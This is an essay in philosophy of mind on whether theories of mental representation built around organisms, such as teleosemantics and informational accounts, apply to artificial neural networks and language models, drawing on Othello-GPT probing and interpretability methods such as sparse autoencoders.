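# Extending Theories of Representation from Organisms to Artificial Neural Networks: What Must Change and Whether the Changes Hold Up

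## What must a state do to count as a representation in an organism?

In philosophy and cognitive science, a representation is an internal state that stands for something and can be right or wrong about it. Psychologists and neuroscientists use such states to explain a great deal of behaviour. For example, cells in a rat's hippocampus fire in patterns that represent where the rat is. When they fire in the pattern for a different place, the rat sets off in the wrong direction and misses its food. A representation's content is what it is about, and since the 1970s philosophers have been trying to explain how a physical state can have content. One prominent family of theories, teleosemantics, explains content in terms of biological function. More recently, researchers who study the internals of artificial neural networks have begun to describe states inside them as representations. Philosophers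 now disagree over whether the theories developed for animals apply unchanged to networks, apply only with changes, or don't apply.

A written word plausibly gets its meaning from the thoughts of the people who use it, but thoughts cannot get their meaning in the same way. If a brain state had content only because someone interpreted it, the interpreter's own mental states would need content first, and that content would need explaining too. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, therefore looks for an account of underived content whose ingredients are not themselves mental or meaningful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004, revised 2022) separates the question of what makes a state a representation from the question of what gives it its particular content. Most of the debate has been about the second question, and much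 of it uses frogs as the example.

### The frog and the fly

When something small, dark and moving crosses a frog's field of view, the frog's visual system produces a certain pattern of firing, and downstream motor mechanisms respond to the pattern by shooting out the tongue. Where frogs evolved, small, dark, moving things were nutritious often enough for this response to benefit the frogs.

The firing pattern is the vehicle, the physical state that carries the content. The visual system is its producer. The prey-catching mechanisms are its consumer, the part of the system that uses the representation to produce further processing or behaviour. At a first guess, the content is that there is a fly at a certain place now.

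Suppose a frog shoots out its tongue at a scrap of black paper pulled past it on a thread. Most observers would call that a mistake because of what they know about frogs and flies, but their judgment doesn't establish that the frog has misrepresented anything. Misrepresentation, in the sense philosophers need, occurs when a representation gets its object wrong by the system's own standard, and such a standard is difficult to find in a frog.

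### Carrying information

Smoke at the windows raises the probability that a house is on fire, because fires cause smoke. When two states are correlated because of causal links between them, they have a causal-informational relation. The frog's firing pattern has this relation to flies, and nearly every theory of representation begins with such relations.

Neuroscientists can put numbers on them. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, work through a toy experiment in which a participant looks at apples and decides whether to eat them. Let s be the ripeness of the apple and r a neural response. The entropy H(s) measures how uncertain the ripeness is beforehand, and the mutual information I(s; r) = H(s) − H(s | r) measures how much of that uncertainty the response removes. The sensitivity of r to s is then

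I(s; r) / H(s)

which runs from 0, where the response is no help, to 1, where an experimenter could read off the ripeness without error. A high score can mislead. If all the ripe apples in the experiment happen to be red, a response to colour will score well for ripeness too. So Pohl and colleagues also ask whether the response is specific to ripeness, meaning that little else makes it vary, and whether it is invariant to other features such as colour.

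Even a perfect score would not make r a representation. Every effect carries information about its causes, so if carrying information were enough, smoke would represent fire. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) observe in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that representations would then be so common that the notion would no longer explain anything about cognition. Correlation also fails to single out one content. A brain state usually correlates most strongly with the brain states that immediately cause it or result from it, and less strongly with things outside the head. Picking the strongest external correlation would not solve this problem. Shea points out that an animal may rely on a state that only slightly raises the probability of a predator nearby, because the stakes are so high.

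Other theories start from structural correspondence, a mapping under which relations among internal states mirror relations among external things, as distances between symbols on a map mirror distances on the ground. This criterion alone also counts far too many states as representations.

### Using the information

Smoke becomes a candidate for representing fire when a system uses it, as when a person sees the smoke and runs out of the house. This further condition is called exploitation. A system exploits a correlation or correspondence when it uses it in a way that explains the system's success at a task. For example, neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) fire when edges appear in the scene, and later stages of processing use that firing to pick out objects and guide behaviour. The firing pattern in the frog also meets the condition, because its correlation with food explains why the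 frog's tongue strikes bring in food.

To count as a representation, a state must play a causal role in later processing and behaviour, a property Pohl and colleagues call functionality. Their description of the apple experiment includes a brain area that lacks it. The response spills over into this area from neighbouring tissue, but the area plays no part in processing ripeness, so its activity does not qualify, however well it correlates with ripeness. Neuroscientists and philosophers have arrived at much the same two requirements, that a state carry information and that it be used.

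The pair still makes error impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with a deliberately crude causal theory, on which a state represents that an F is present if and only if every state of that type is caused by the presence of an F. Joan sees a small fox and forms what we would ordinarily call a false belief that there is a cat. On the crude theory she has made no mistake, because small foxes are now among the causes of that type of state, and its content is therefore *a cat or a small fox*. The same reasoning applies to any apparent error, since whatever caused it becomes part of the content.

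Adding a consumer does not solve this problem. The frog shoots its tongue at the paper just as it does at the fly, and even if we knew everything that causes the firing pattern and everything the pattern causes, we would have no reason to count one episode as a success and the other as a failure. The same is true of V1 neurons that fire in response to the Kanizsa triangle, a drawing in which people see the sides of a triangle where the page is blank.

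### Functions that things can fail to perform

A function can supply the standard, because a thing can have a function and fail to perform it. Most of these theories use the selected-effects function, which is the effect of a trait that explains, through past selection or learning, why the trait is still there. For example, hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise. Past hearts helped animals survive and reproduce by pumping, so pumping is the function and the noise is a by-product.

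Karen Neander gave an influential definition of function in 1991, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. The function of an item X in an organism O is to do what items of that type did to contribute to the inclusive fitness of O's ancestors (roughly, their reproductive success, counting help to relatives), provided that this contribution caused natural selection to favour the genotype behind X. Because function depends on this history, an item can malfunction. A pineal gland too damaged to secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, because earlier glands did so and that is why pineal glands exist now. Robert Cummins's rival account identifies a part's function with its actual contribution to some activity of the whole system. Defenders of selected-effects accounts like Neander's object that a part that had lost the capacity would then have lost the function too,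 and so would not be malfunctioning.

On this view, selection kept the edge-detecting neurons in V1 because their firing carried information about edges and the rest of the visual system used that information. A neuron that fires where there is no edge fails to perform its function, and that failure is the misrepresentation. The norm here is descriptive and implies nothing about what anyone ought to do.

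On this account, a state can represent something even if it is usually wrong. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, imagines vervet monkeys so cautious that clouds and aeroplanes set off most of their eagle calls. The calls still mean that there is an eagle, because the benefit that explains why they exist came only from the times when an eagle was overhead. Looking up at a cloud just wasted effort. Similarly, the function of sperm is to fertilise an egg, even though hardly any of them do.

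The history does not have to be evolutionary either. Several theorists let individual learning establish functions, and Justin Garson would count any process that retains some items in preference to others, including selection among connections in a developing brain. But these theories do require some history. A well-known objection is that, on these theories, "Swampman", a perfect duplicate of a person formed by accident, would have no functions and no contents.

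According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, internal representations carry information about the world, have the function of carrying it, and guide the system appropriately because they carry it. They say philosophers of cognitive science largely agree on these conditions, which is fair at least for those who want a naturalistic theory. But these philosophers disagree about which part of the history settles what a state is about, and the major theories assign different contents to the frog's state.

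### Four ways of fixing the content

In Ruth Millikan's theory, a representation's content is determined by its consumer, the system that uses it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs the theory, the content is whatever the representation had to correspond to for ancestral consumers to perform their function in the way that led to their preservation. The frog's prey-catching system functions to provide food, and tongue strikes provided food when there was food within reach at the place and time of the signal. The content is therefore *there is frog food here now*, and a frog that snaps at black paper has misrepresented the paper as food.

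The same procedure gives specific contents where signals vary. Returning honeybees dance in the hive, and other bees fly off in a direction and for a distance that depend on the dance. In Shea's illustration, two seconds of vertical waggling might correspond to nectar 400 metres away towards the sun, because flights prompted by such dances fed the colony when nectar was there. Papineau's general rule is that if a consumer whose biological purpose is to achieve an end E responds to R with behaviour B, then R represents the condition C that ensures that B will bring about E. The end can be narrower than survival. A monkey's thirst has the purpose of getting water into its body, so the states that guide its drinking represent water even when water will do it no good.

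Defining content by success conditions can make it too specific, though. A tongue strike doesn't benefit a frog if the fly is infected or a crow is nearby. Neander argued that Millikan is therefore committed to a content like *food that is not infected, with no crow nearby*. Millikan replies that the visual system could have the function of producing states with such specific content only if it were sensitive to signals carrying that information, and no such signals reach the frog. The reply has some force, but it uses facts about the producer to limit the content that the consumer's needs would otherwise determine, and commentators disagree about whether her original theory allowed that.

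Neander's own theory starts with the producer of the representation. She holds that sensory systems have response functions, meaning that selection favoured them for entering certain states in response to certain causes. A sensory state represents whatever the system has the function of responding to by entering that state. Selection cannot have favoured frogs' visual systems for responding to nutritional value, because no frog's visual system has ever been causally sensitive to it. The content is therefore *something small, dark and moving*. A frog that snaps at the paper represents it correctly, even though the paper isn't food. Frogs can still misrepresent things on this view. For instance, frogs with damage to the thalamus will try to catch an experimenter's hand or their own limbs.

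Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu shows how theories can disagree about what a state represents. The kimu are colour-blind creatures until a mutation gives some of them a brain state, B, that occurs in response to red. They enjoy being in B, so they climb a hill each morning to look at the sunrise. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the climbers survive only because they are out of reach. On Millikan's theory, B means that the place is free of snorf. On Neander's, it means red. Pietroski points out that the kimu would also approach a red flag planted among the snorf, which seems to count against Millikan's reading. Millikan accepts the reading anyway, and Carolyn Price defends it on the ground that avoiding predators is a better reason for climbing a hill than seeing something red. Neander's answer seems better as an account of what the kimu's senses register, and it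 agrees with mainstream vision science, in which the visual system represents surface features before it represents anything deeper. But her theory covers only sensory and perceptual states. Thoughts about tomorrow need some other account, because nothing about tomorrow has caused them.

Fred Dretske explained representation in terms of both information and learning. In his strict sense, a state indicates a condition only if the condition obtains and the state makes it certain, given suitable background circumstances, so indication can never be false. He identified representation with having the *function* of indicating something, which a state can have even when it fails to indicate that thing. In his later work, the functions that matter for explaining behaviour come from learning within one lifetime. For example, an animal learns to reach to the right when a light comes on because the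 light indicates a peanut on the right. This information explains why the habit took hold, and it becomes the content of the internal state that now drives the reaching. The explanation doesn't need to appeal to any evolutionary function of the learning mechanism.

Shea builds on this. His theory has no need of a separate consumer, which he counts as an advantage, because brains are so full of feedback and cross-connections that it is hard to say in a principled way where producing stops and consuming begins. He starts from what the whole system achieves. An output is a task function of a system if it meets two conditions:

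- It is robust: the system produces it in response to a range of different inputs and under a range of different relevant external conditions.
- Something has stabilised it, either natural selection, or learning from feedback, or its contribution to the persistence of the individual organism. (Shea also accepts deliberate design in place of stabilisation, but sets it aside as a source of underived content, since it depends on the designer's mind.)

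A ball that shakes itself to the bottom of a crater from any starting point fails the test because its shaking does not respond to any input. A chickadee that returns to its hidden food passes on all three kinds of stabilisation. Content is part of the explanation of how the system performs its task functions. Internal components represent relevant features of the environment if they carry information about those features or correspond to them structurally, and if the processing works because of those relations.

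Persistence is less secure than the other two stabilising processes, selection and feedback. When an *E. coli* bacterium meets a rising concentration of a harmful chemical, it tumbles and swims off in a new direction, and it is around to tumble again partly because tumbling kept it alive. *Teleosemantics and Pluralism about Functions*, a 2026 symposium paper, argues that persistence cannot set the standard of success Shea needs, since a process does so only if it favours some outcomes over others because of their consequences. Shea's own description gives this objection some support. He grants that a behaviour that keeps an organism alive makes everything the organism does more likely, whereas selection and feedback favour that behaviour in particular.

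Millikan derives the functions of learnt states from the evolutionary function of the mechanism that produced them. This works well when the mechanism is specialised. An infant's face-learning system has the function of tracking individuals, so what it learns about one face has the function of tracking that person. The approach works less well for general-purpose learning. Suppose someone learns the pattern of a loon's song just by hearing it. The mechanism's function is to find useful regularities in sound, which does not settle whether the new state should track loons, this loon, or a pattern in the sound waves. Shea argues that feedback can supply the specific function directly. When a person in an experiment learns to press one key for one picture because doing so earns points, the points explain why the disposition exists, without any appeal to how learning evolved.

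### A fly, or anything small, dark and moving?

Millikan and Neander's disagreement over the frog is one instance of the disjunction problem, which is to explain why a state means one thing rather than another that accompanies it, or the disjunction of the two. Jerry Fodor raised this problem against teleosemantics by imagining a pond where all flies are small dark moving things and all small dark moving things are flies. Snapping at flies there is exactly as adaptive as snapping at small dark moving things. If we can describe the function of the frog's detector either way, its content depends on our choice of words, and the theory has failed to ground content in nature.

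The problem remains even when the properties do not occur together, because selection favours a trait for a chain of effects. In Neander's example, a change in haemoglobin increased oxygen uptake in an antelope population. This let the animals move to higher ground, where richer summer pasture improved their health. Every step helped to preserve the trait. Likewise, the frog's responding to small dark things, catching them and digesting them all contributed to selection.

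Millikan and Neander each have a principled way to choose a link in the chain, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their theories have ample resources to answer both versions of the problem. Nicholas Agar instead combines the properties, so that the content is *small, dark, moving frog food*. Manolo Martínez proposes that the content is the natural kind that explains why the properties occur together, which makes it something like *fly*. Karl Bergman would leave the frog's content somewhat indeterminate, like the meaning of a vague word, and adds that this would explain why experts keep disagreeing about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière go further and call the traditional worries about determinacy misguided once we treat these theories as scientific explanations.

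Bergman's tolerance of multiple candidate contents seems too hasty in the frog's case. Whether the frog makes an error when it snaps at the paper depends on which content we pick, and functions were brought in to account for error. Shea offers a better guide by requiring any theory of content to make contents as determinate as the explanations of success and failure that use them. Bergman's tolerance is harmless when the same cases count as errors under every candidate content, but otherwise someone has to choose among the candidates.

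### A fly, or a pattern of light on the retina?

The frog's firing pattern also carries information about everything on the causal path from the fly to the brain, including the light the fly reflects and the image on the retina. The distality problem is to explain why the state represents the fly, or its visible features, rather than these more proximal links. People clearly represent distant things. Someone who sees a chair across the room walks over and sits on it, which would make no sense if the visual state represented a pattern on the retina.

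Dretske uses marine bacteria to show that a state's function may not settle what it represents. Some species contain tiny magnets that pull them along the earth's magnetic field, down towards the low-oxygen sediment where they can live. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, they will swim upwards and die. If the magnets have the function of indicating oxygen-free sediment, this is a case of misrepresentation. If their function is to indicate local magnetic north, there is no error. Natural selection does not decide between these functions, because the magnets indicate sediment only by indicating north. Adding a second detector, such as one for light, would not settle the matter either, because the state might then represent *north or reduced light*.

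Dretske concluded that a state has determinate content only if the organism can learn any number of new ways to detect the same distant feature, so that no fixed list of proximal signals could be what the state is about. A serious drawback is that innate perception would then have no determinate content, and he later seems to have dropped this as a general requirement. Millikan can answer more simply that a frog's perceptual state is not about the retinal image, because retinal images do not feed frogs. Neander answers that selection favoured responding to light from the object as a means of responding to the object, and never the reverse. Peter Schulte defends the consistency of her answer against critics, but thinks it gives the wrong contents in some cases, possibly including smell, and has proposed a modified version.

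The bacteria also raise the question of whether anything so simple should count as representing at all. Tyler Burge objects that teleosemantic theories attribute representations to plants and bacteria, whose behaviour can be explained just as well without them. On Millikan's theory, arguably every living thing has representations, and on Shea's, even a plant that closes its flowers in response to both temperature and light is minimally robust. Some defenders accept this result, while others add requirements. Schulte requires sensory systems with constancy mechanisms, such as those that keep perceived size stable as an object recedes. Patrick Butlin requires an "active consumer", in which one process generates behaviour and a distinct process coordinates it with conditions in the environment. Theorists who agree on the three basic conditions can therefore disagree about whether a simple system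 represents anything.

### How a neural network computes and learns

An artificial neural network is a very large mathematical function built in layers. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training that determine how each layer transforms its input. Its activations are the numbers it computes when it processes a particular input, so they vary with the input.

A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, first splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers that can be treated as a point in a high-dimensional space. Each layer updates each vector using information from the others, so the vector for "bank" can differ after "river" and after "savings". The model uses the final vectors to compute a probability for every possible next token. When interpretability researchers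 say that a model represents something, they usually take the vehicle to be an activation vector or a direction in activation space.

In pre-training, the first stage of training, the model receives a passage from an enormous collection of text and assigns probabilities to the next token. An algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows. The usual measure of error is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual token, so the error is near zero when p is close to 1 and large when p is small. The algorithm then changes every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this step across the whole collection. As Coelho Mollo and Millière explain, words that occur in similar contexts end up with vectors that lie close together. The error measure compares predicted text only with actual text, not with the world.

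Post-training changes the measure of success. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on instructions paired with good responses. In preference tuning, human judges compare pairs of responses and mark the better one, by criteria such as helpfulness, harmlessness or factual accuracy. One method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses these judgements to train a second model that predicts how people would rate a response, then adjusts the language model to get high predicted ratings without moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Direct preference optimisation raises the probability of the preferred responses without using a second model. Developers also train models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as calculations with known results or code that must pass tests, and reinforce whatever computation led to a correct answer. After training, the weights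 normally stay fixed, and a conversation with a user changes only the activations.

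## Why do these theories not fit neural networks as they stand?

Philosophers developed their conditions for what counts as a representation with frogs, bees and people in mind, and a language model acquires its internal states very differently. Dimitri Coelho Mollo, who wrote *The Vector Grounding Problem* with Raphaël Millière, describes three positions on this difference in an abstract for the 2026 meeting of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology. The existing theories might apply to current AI systems in full, they might apply only with important changes, or networks might need substantially different theories.

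*Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (Coelho Mollo, 2026) gives two reasons to doubt that the theories fully apply. First, almost all current systems are disembodied software without direct causal-informational relations to the world, and they learn from texts and photographs that people made. Second, it is unclear whether they undergo the kind of selection the theories require. They do not evolve by natural selection, and their training may not be genuine learning, or may not be the kind that can give a state a representational function.

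He finds it plausible that the theories apply with changes, but says it remains unclear what the changes are, how extensive they must be, and whether they are tenable. At least two changes seem necessary. A theory for networks would have to accept that indirect relations to the world, all of them passing through human beings, are sufficient for representation. It would also have to accept a selection process other than natural selection, perhaps a learning-like process during training.

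Neither change guarantees that a network's states represent the world. Even if indirect relations are enough for a network to carry information, its states might be about human representations of the world instead. And even if training selects states, a state represents the world only if its selection rationale, the fact that explains why training kept it, is a fact about the world. Suppose a state helps a model answer questions about the boiling point of water. Training may have kept the state because it tracked the temperature at which water boils, or because it tracked what people write about boiling water. Coelho Mollo concludes that if only the second kind of explanation is available, networks represent only how certain human populations represent things.

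He thinks separate theories for networks could be fruitful, but a theory that again relied on information and selection might be a modified version of the old ones.

His case against fully applying these theories to neural networks depends partly on how he states their conditions. He says that representations must have been naturally selected, whereas Dretske, Garson and Shea already allow learning to establish functions. Their theories don't exclude networks merely for lacking natural selection, but it remains open whether training is enough like learning. A network could therefore satisfy one biological theory as it stands and fail another.

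### Five differences between networks and organisms

A text-trained network has no direct causal contact with most of what it might represent, so it may not meet the causal-informational condition. Stevan Harnad illustrated the worry in 1990 with someone who knows no language and tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more characters. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models face a similar problem, although they compute with vectors instead of symbols. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) also lists a causal-informational link to external things as the first requirement when we apply theories of mental content to language models.

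However, the condition does not obviously require a direct link. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that people learn about quarks and ancient cities through instruments, diagrams and books. They acknowledge that language models differ substantially from organisms because they depend completely on human mediation. Someone who reads about Troy has usually seen a city, whereas a model trained only on text has not. The difference is smaller for recent robot models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training data include images, records of the robot's bodily states, and sequences of actions.

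The training data are themselves representations, which is a separate problem from their indirectness. Texts contain claims about the world that can be false, whereas a geologist's evidence about an ancient flood, such as layers of rock, is indirect but contains no claims. A network might therefore carry information about the world and still represent only what people say about it. This possibility is a difficulty for the part of each theory that determines content.

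The problem resembles the question of whether the frog represents the fly or the image on its retina. Millikan can answer that retinal images do not feed frogs, but this answer does not carry over easily to pre-training, where matching the text is what lowers the training error. If most of the texts on some subject repeat the same mistake, a state that reproduces the mistake lowers that error. The state could be misrepresenting the subject or correctly representing what people write, so it is also unclear what counts as misrepresentation.

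Neural networks did not evolve by natural selection, so they may not meet the function condition. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) asks whether a system with the right internal organisation but the wrong history could have genuine content, and suggests that functions need not depend on biological evolution alone. Swampman raises the same question, but a trained network has a stronger case because it has a long history in which the training algorithm altered it according to which internal arrangements did better. Whether this is the right kind of history depends on the theory. Neander's 1991 definition of function refers to ancestors, inclusive fitness and genotypes, and a network has none of these.

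A model's weights usually stay frozen during use, so a conversation can produce states that no training episode reinforced. This is a difficulty for theories that derive functions from learning. Suppose a user mentions that her sister lives in Lima, and the model later uses this to suggest a time for a phone call. Some of its activations carry information about the sister, but training never rewarded the model for tracking her. Those activations would have to derive their function from that of a more general mechanism that training did shape, much as Millikan derives the functions of learnt states from those of the mechanisms that produce them.

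Frozen weights also lead to an objection about belief. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, discuss Grace Helton's argument that we have a belief only if we ought to revise it given strong counter-evidence, and that we ought to revise it only if we can. On this view, a model that can no longer learn has no beliefs. They reply that models do learn within a conversation. For example, a model is often better at giving Marie Curie's nationality after it has seen Einstein's and Gandhi's. The change lasts only for that conversation, but people forget things too. Helton's requirement also applies to belief, and the requirements for representation are weaker. A frog that never learns to ignore black paper still has representations according to all the theories in the previous section. Frozen weights therefore seem less serious than the other mismatches.

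Finally, a network is an artefact that does not have to keep itself alive. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026), a paper about consciousness, contrasts organisms, which build and maintain their own bodies, with AI systems, whose training minimises an error measure imposed from outside. If we apply this contrast to content, it threatens any theory on which a system's functions depend on what helps that system persist. It also suggests that any functions a network has come from its designers, in which case its content would derive from human minds.

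But most of these theories do not require survival to be at stake in each case. In Shea's key-press example, points in an experiment were enough. Designers also do not choose a network's internal states one by one. They choose the architecture, the data and the error measure, and interpretability researchers then have to find out which states resulted. Some philosophers accept the dependence on people. In an abstract published by ESPP (2026), Iwan Williams prefers deployment functions, which come from the tasks people use a system for.

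### The case that language models already qualify

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that the leading theories of mental representation apply almost fully to language models. They take conditions from these theories and argue that the models meet each one. They hypothesize that the models' activations can refer to things in the world and be true or false, but leave aside whether the text that models produce is meaningful.

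Goldstein and Levinstein's main example is Othello-GPT, a small language model that Li and colleagues trained in 2023 on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The model received sequences such as "F5 D6 C3", with no rules or picture of the board, and learned to produce mostly legal moves. Li and colleagues then trained probes, which are separate classifiers that predict a feature from a model's activations. The probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. Goldstein and Levinstein take this as evidence that the activations carry information about the board, as informational theories require.

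A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information. The activations might only record the list of moves, and the probe might have learned enough about Othello to work out the board from them. To rule this out, the researchers edited the activations to match a different board, and the model's predicted moves changed to fit. This is evidence that the model's representations of the board affect what it does, a condition on representation that Goldstein and Levinstein trace to Jerry Fodor. They also cite later work in which researchers traced longer chains of internal steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. For example, the model activated features for possible rhymes before it wrote the line of verse that ended in one.

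Fodor also required representations to interact in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning. The evidence that they do so in neural networks is that models generalise. Every game of Othello begins with one of four moves. When researchers left all the games with one of these openings out of the training data, the model played just as well after that opening. Shai and colleagues trained networks on sequences of symbols generated by a process with hidden states. The networks' activations formed a geometric pattern that matched the probabilities an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states after seeing the same symbols.

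For structural theories, they cite Patel and Pavlick's colour experiments. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3, which had learned only from text, a few examples that paired shades of red with their numerical colour codes. It could then name shades of blue from their codes, although the prompt contained no examples of blue. Abdou and colleagues also found that text-only models arrange colour terms in a way that partly matches human judgements of colour similarity.

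The last condition is the teleosemantic one. Goldstein and Levinstein describe training as artificial selection, in which weight configurations that reduce prediction error tend to survive. The one important difference from evolution, they say, is that mutations are random, whereas the training algorithm changes weights in the direction that lowers the error. They argue that this does not matter because both processes establish a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal pursuit of it.

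They also answer the objection that text cuts a model off from the world. Cats cause text about cats, which in turn causes activations about cats, so there is a causal chain, though a long one. And a state need not be an effect of what it represents. In Dennis Stampe's 1977 example, a drop in air pressure causes both a barometer's reading and a storm, and the reading represents the storm although neither causes the other. Goldstein and Levinstein add that even if the objection succeeded, it would apply only to models trained on text alone, and models with the same basic architecture can also learn from images.

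They acknowledge evidence on the other side. Some models that have learned that A is B cannot say that B is A, and Othello-GPT may rely partly on thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general principles. They also say they want to clarify the terms of the debate more than settle it.

Goldstein and Levinstein make a strong case in their survey that some networks carry information and use it. Othello is an unusually favourable example, though, because the list of moves completely determines the board, whereas no collection of texts completely determines the facts about cats. Their argument also needs a generous reading of a condition at several points.

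One of these is the causal chain from cats to activations. They think a causal theory can already accept links that are wholly mediated by humans, whereas Coelho Mollo thinks accepting them changes the theory. The barometer example gives some support to the first view, since Stampe had reasons unrelated to AI for allowing indirect relations. But nothing in that example is itself a representation, so it does not show that the theory can accept a chain that runs through other people's representations.

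Fodor's own theory may even imply that a text-only model represents words rather than the things they refer to. He held that our concept of a zebra is about zebras because painted mules trigger it only because zebras do. In a trained text-only model, cats affect the relevant activations only through words such as "cat", and the word would still produce those activations if cats stopped causing people to write about them. The activations therefore seem to depend on the word in the way Fodor thought our concept depends on zebras. Anyone who thinks they are about cats will have to revise his test or explain why it doesn't apply.

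The structural evidence has a similar weakness. Abdou and colleagues found an arrangement of colour terms that mirrors human similarity judgements, which fits Coelho Mollo's worry that networks represent human ways of representing. Patel and Pavlick tested GPT-3's answers, which are only indirect evidence about the structure of its internal states. Goldstein and Levinstein agree that structure alone cannot determine what a state refers to, because many different things can share a structure.

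The generous reading matters most for teleosemantics. Goldstein and Levinstein say that on standard views natural selection determines function, and then offer training as an analogous process, which widens the condition for a theory like Neander's. They also attribute functions to weight configurations but content to activations, so they need to explain how activations inherit functions from weights. And if training selects weights for reducing prediction error, their obvious function is to predict text. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that tracking the world could be a means to that, since some grasp of physics would help a model predict the words of a physics textbook. This is plausible, but a probe that finds information about physics in an activation state would not show that training kept the state because it carried that information.

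None of this refutes Goldstein and Levinstein. Someone can agree with them and deny that the theories have changed, on the grounds that the broader conditions were there all along. But those conditions need the same justification whether we call them an interpretation of the theories or a modification.

### How to tell a principled change from an ad hoc one

Philosophers of science have long distinguished reasonable changes to a theory from ad hoc ones, whose only purpose is to protect the theory from a counterexample. Karl Popper, in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), held that we should accept an auxiliary hypothesis only if it makes the theory easier to test. Imre Lakatos developed this idea in 1970, calling a series of changes progressive if it predicted new facts and some of the predictions were confirmed, and degenerating if it only accommodated known facts.

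The standard example comes from astronomy. By the 1840s, astronomers knew that Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and proposed that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course. He calculated where the planet should be, and in 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within about one degree of that position. Le Verrier later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Nobody confirmed that it existed, and Einstein's general theory of relativity explained the anomaly in 1915. The Vulcan hypothesis was false, but it wasn't ad hoc, because astronomers could look for the planet. It would have become ad hoc if its defenders had explained each failed search by saying that Vulcan was impossible to see.

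Theories of content rarely predict anything as definite as the position of a planet, so they need some further tests. Coelho Mollo and Millière list four things that any good theory of content for networks should do: distinguish content from mere correlation, explain how error is possible, identify the vehicles, and help predict what happens when we intervene on them. The tests below combine this list with the ideas of Popper and Lakatos and with the problem of smoke and fire from the previous section. The combination is new here and is not an agreed standard in the field. A principled modification should meet all four:

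1. It has grounds independent of AI. For instance, there may be a human or animal case that the original theory already handled badly.
2. It keeps the explanatory work that made representation worth positing, as Coelho Mollo and Millière describe it.
3. It does not give content to every state that correlates with something.
4. It has consequences that could turn out to be false.

A theory can pass the third test and still assign content to some simple systems. Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post, asks how a language model differs from a PID controller, a simple feedback device that can, for example, hold an oven at a set temperature. People tune the controller until it works well, so its internal states also seem to be there because they guide successful behaviour. A defender of the theory could accept that the controller has a few very simple representations,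 just as some philosophers accept that bacteria do. But if the modified theory also assigned content to states that the controller never uses, it would no longer distinguish representing something from merely correlating with it.

The fourth test is the hardest to apply, because a theory of content is partly a proposal about how to use the word "representation", and no experiment can refute a definition. But a modified theory can still lead to claims that experiments can refute. Suppose it implies that Othello-GPT has a state representing the board because tracking the board helped the model predict moves. If researchers edit that state, the predicted moves should change to suit the new board. And a model whose training never rewarded tracking the board should be less likely to develop such a state. If neither held, there would be good reason to doubt that the state represents the board.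 A defender who then changed the attributed content just to fit the result would be like someone who defends the existence of Vulcan by saying that it is impossible to see.

Modifications also differ in size. A small modification adds a new instance of a condition that the theory already has. If biologists discovered an unfamiliar kind of learning from feedback in octopuses, Shea could add it to the processes that establish functions without changing his account of what such a process does. A medium modification widens the condition, for example by extending a theory based only on natural selection to include learning within one lifetime. A large modification replaces the condition, as would happen if Millikan or Neander gave up selected effects for Cummins's account, which is based only on current contributions.

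The same change can be small for one theory and medium for another. Counting network training as a source of functions may be a small change to Shea's theory, if training is a kind of learning from feedback, but it would be at least a medium one to Neander's 1991 definition. A small change can also be unprincipled. For example, adding gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, to a list of processes that give things functions merely because networks undergo it would be a small change with no grounds independent of AI.

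## What in a network carries content, what uses it, and when is it wrong?

To show that a network represents something, researchers must identify the state that carries the content, the part of the network that uses it, and a standard by which the content can be wrong. In a frog, anatomy helps with the first two, because the prey-catching mechanisms are distinct from the visual system that sends them signals. A language model has no such obvious boundary. Its layers all perform the same kinds of arithmetic on long lists of numbers, so researchers must work out which numbers carry the content and which later steps use it.

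### Units, directions and whole vectors

The simplest candidate for a vehicle is a single unit, which is one number in an activation vector and the nearest thing a network has to a neuron. But the same unit often responds to several unrelated things, probably because a network has many more features to represent than units.

A network can represent more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction in activation space, which is a particular mixture of units. Suppose a network has two units and three features, with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point 120 degrees apart. A later layer measures how strongly a feature is present by multiplying the activation vector by that feature's direction, number by number, and adding up the results, treating a negative total as zero. If only the first feature is present, the three totals are 1, −0.5 and −0.5,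 so the layer recovers it exactly, even though the first unit takes part in all three features. If all three are present, the vectors cancel out and the layer recovers nothing. Interpretability researchers call this arrangement superposition, and it works well only when few features occur together. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than there are units.

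To find these directions, researchers often train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each activation vector by adding a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They label each direction, or sparse feature, by reading the passages where it is active. These features are usually easier to label than single units. However, they depend partly on the researchers' settings, since a larger dictionary may split one feature into several. A good reconstruction also doesn't establish that the original network uses the same directions.

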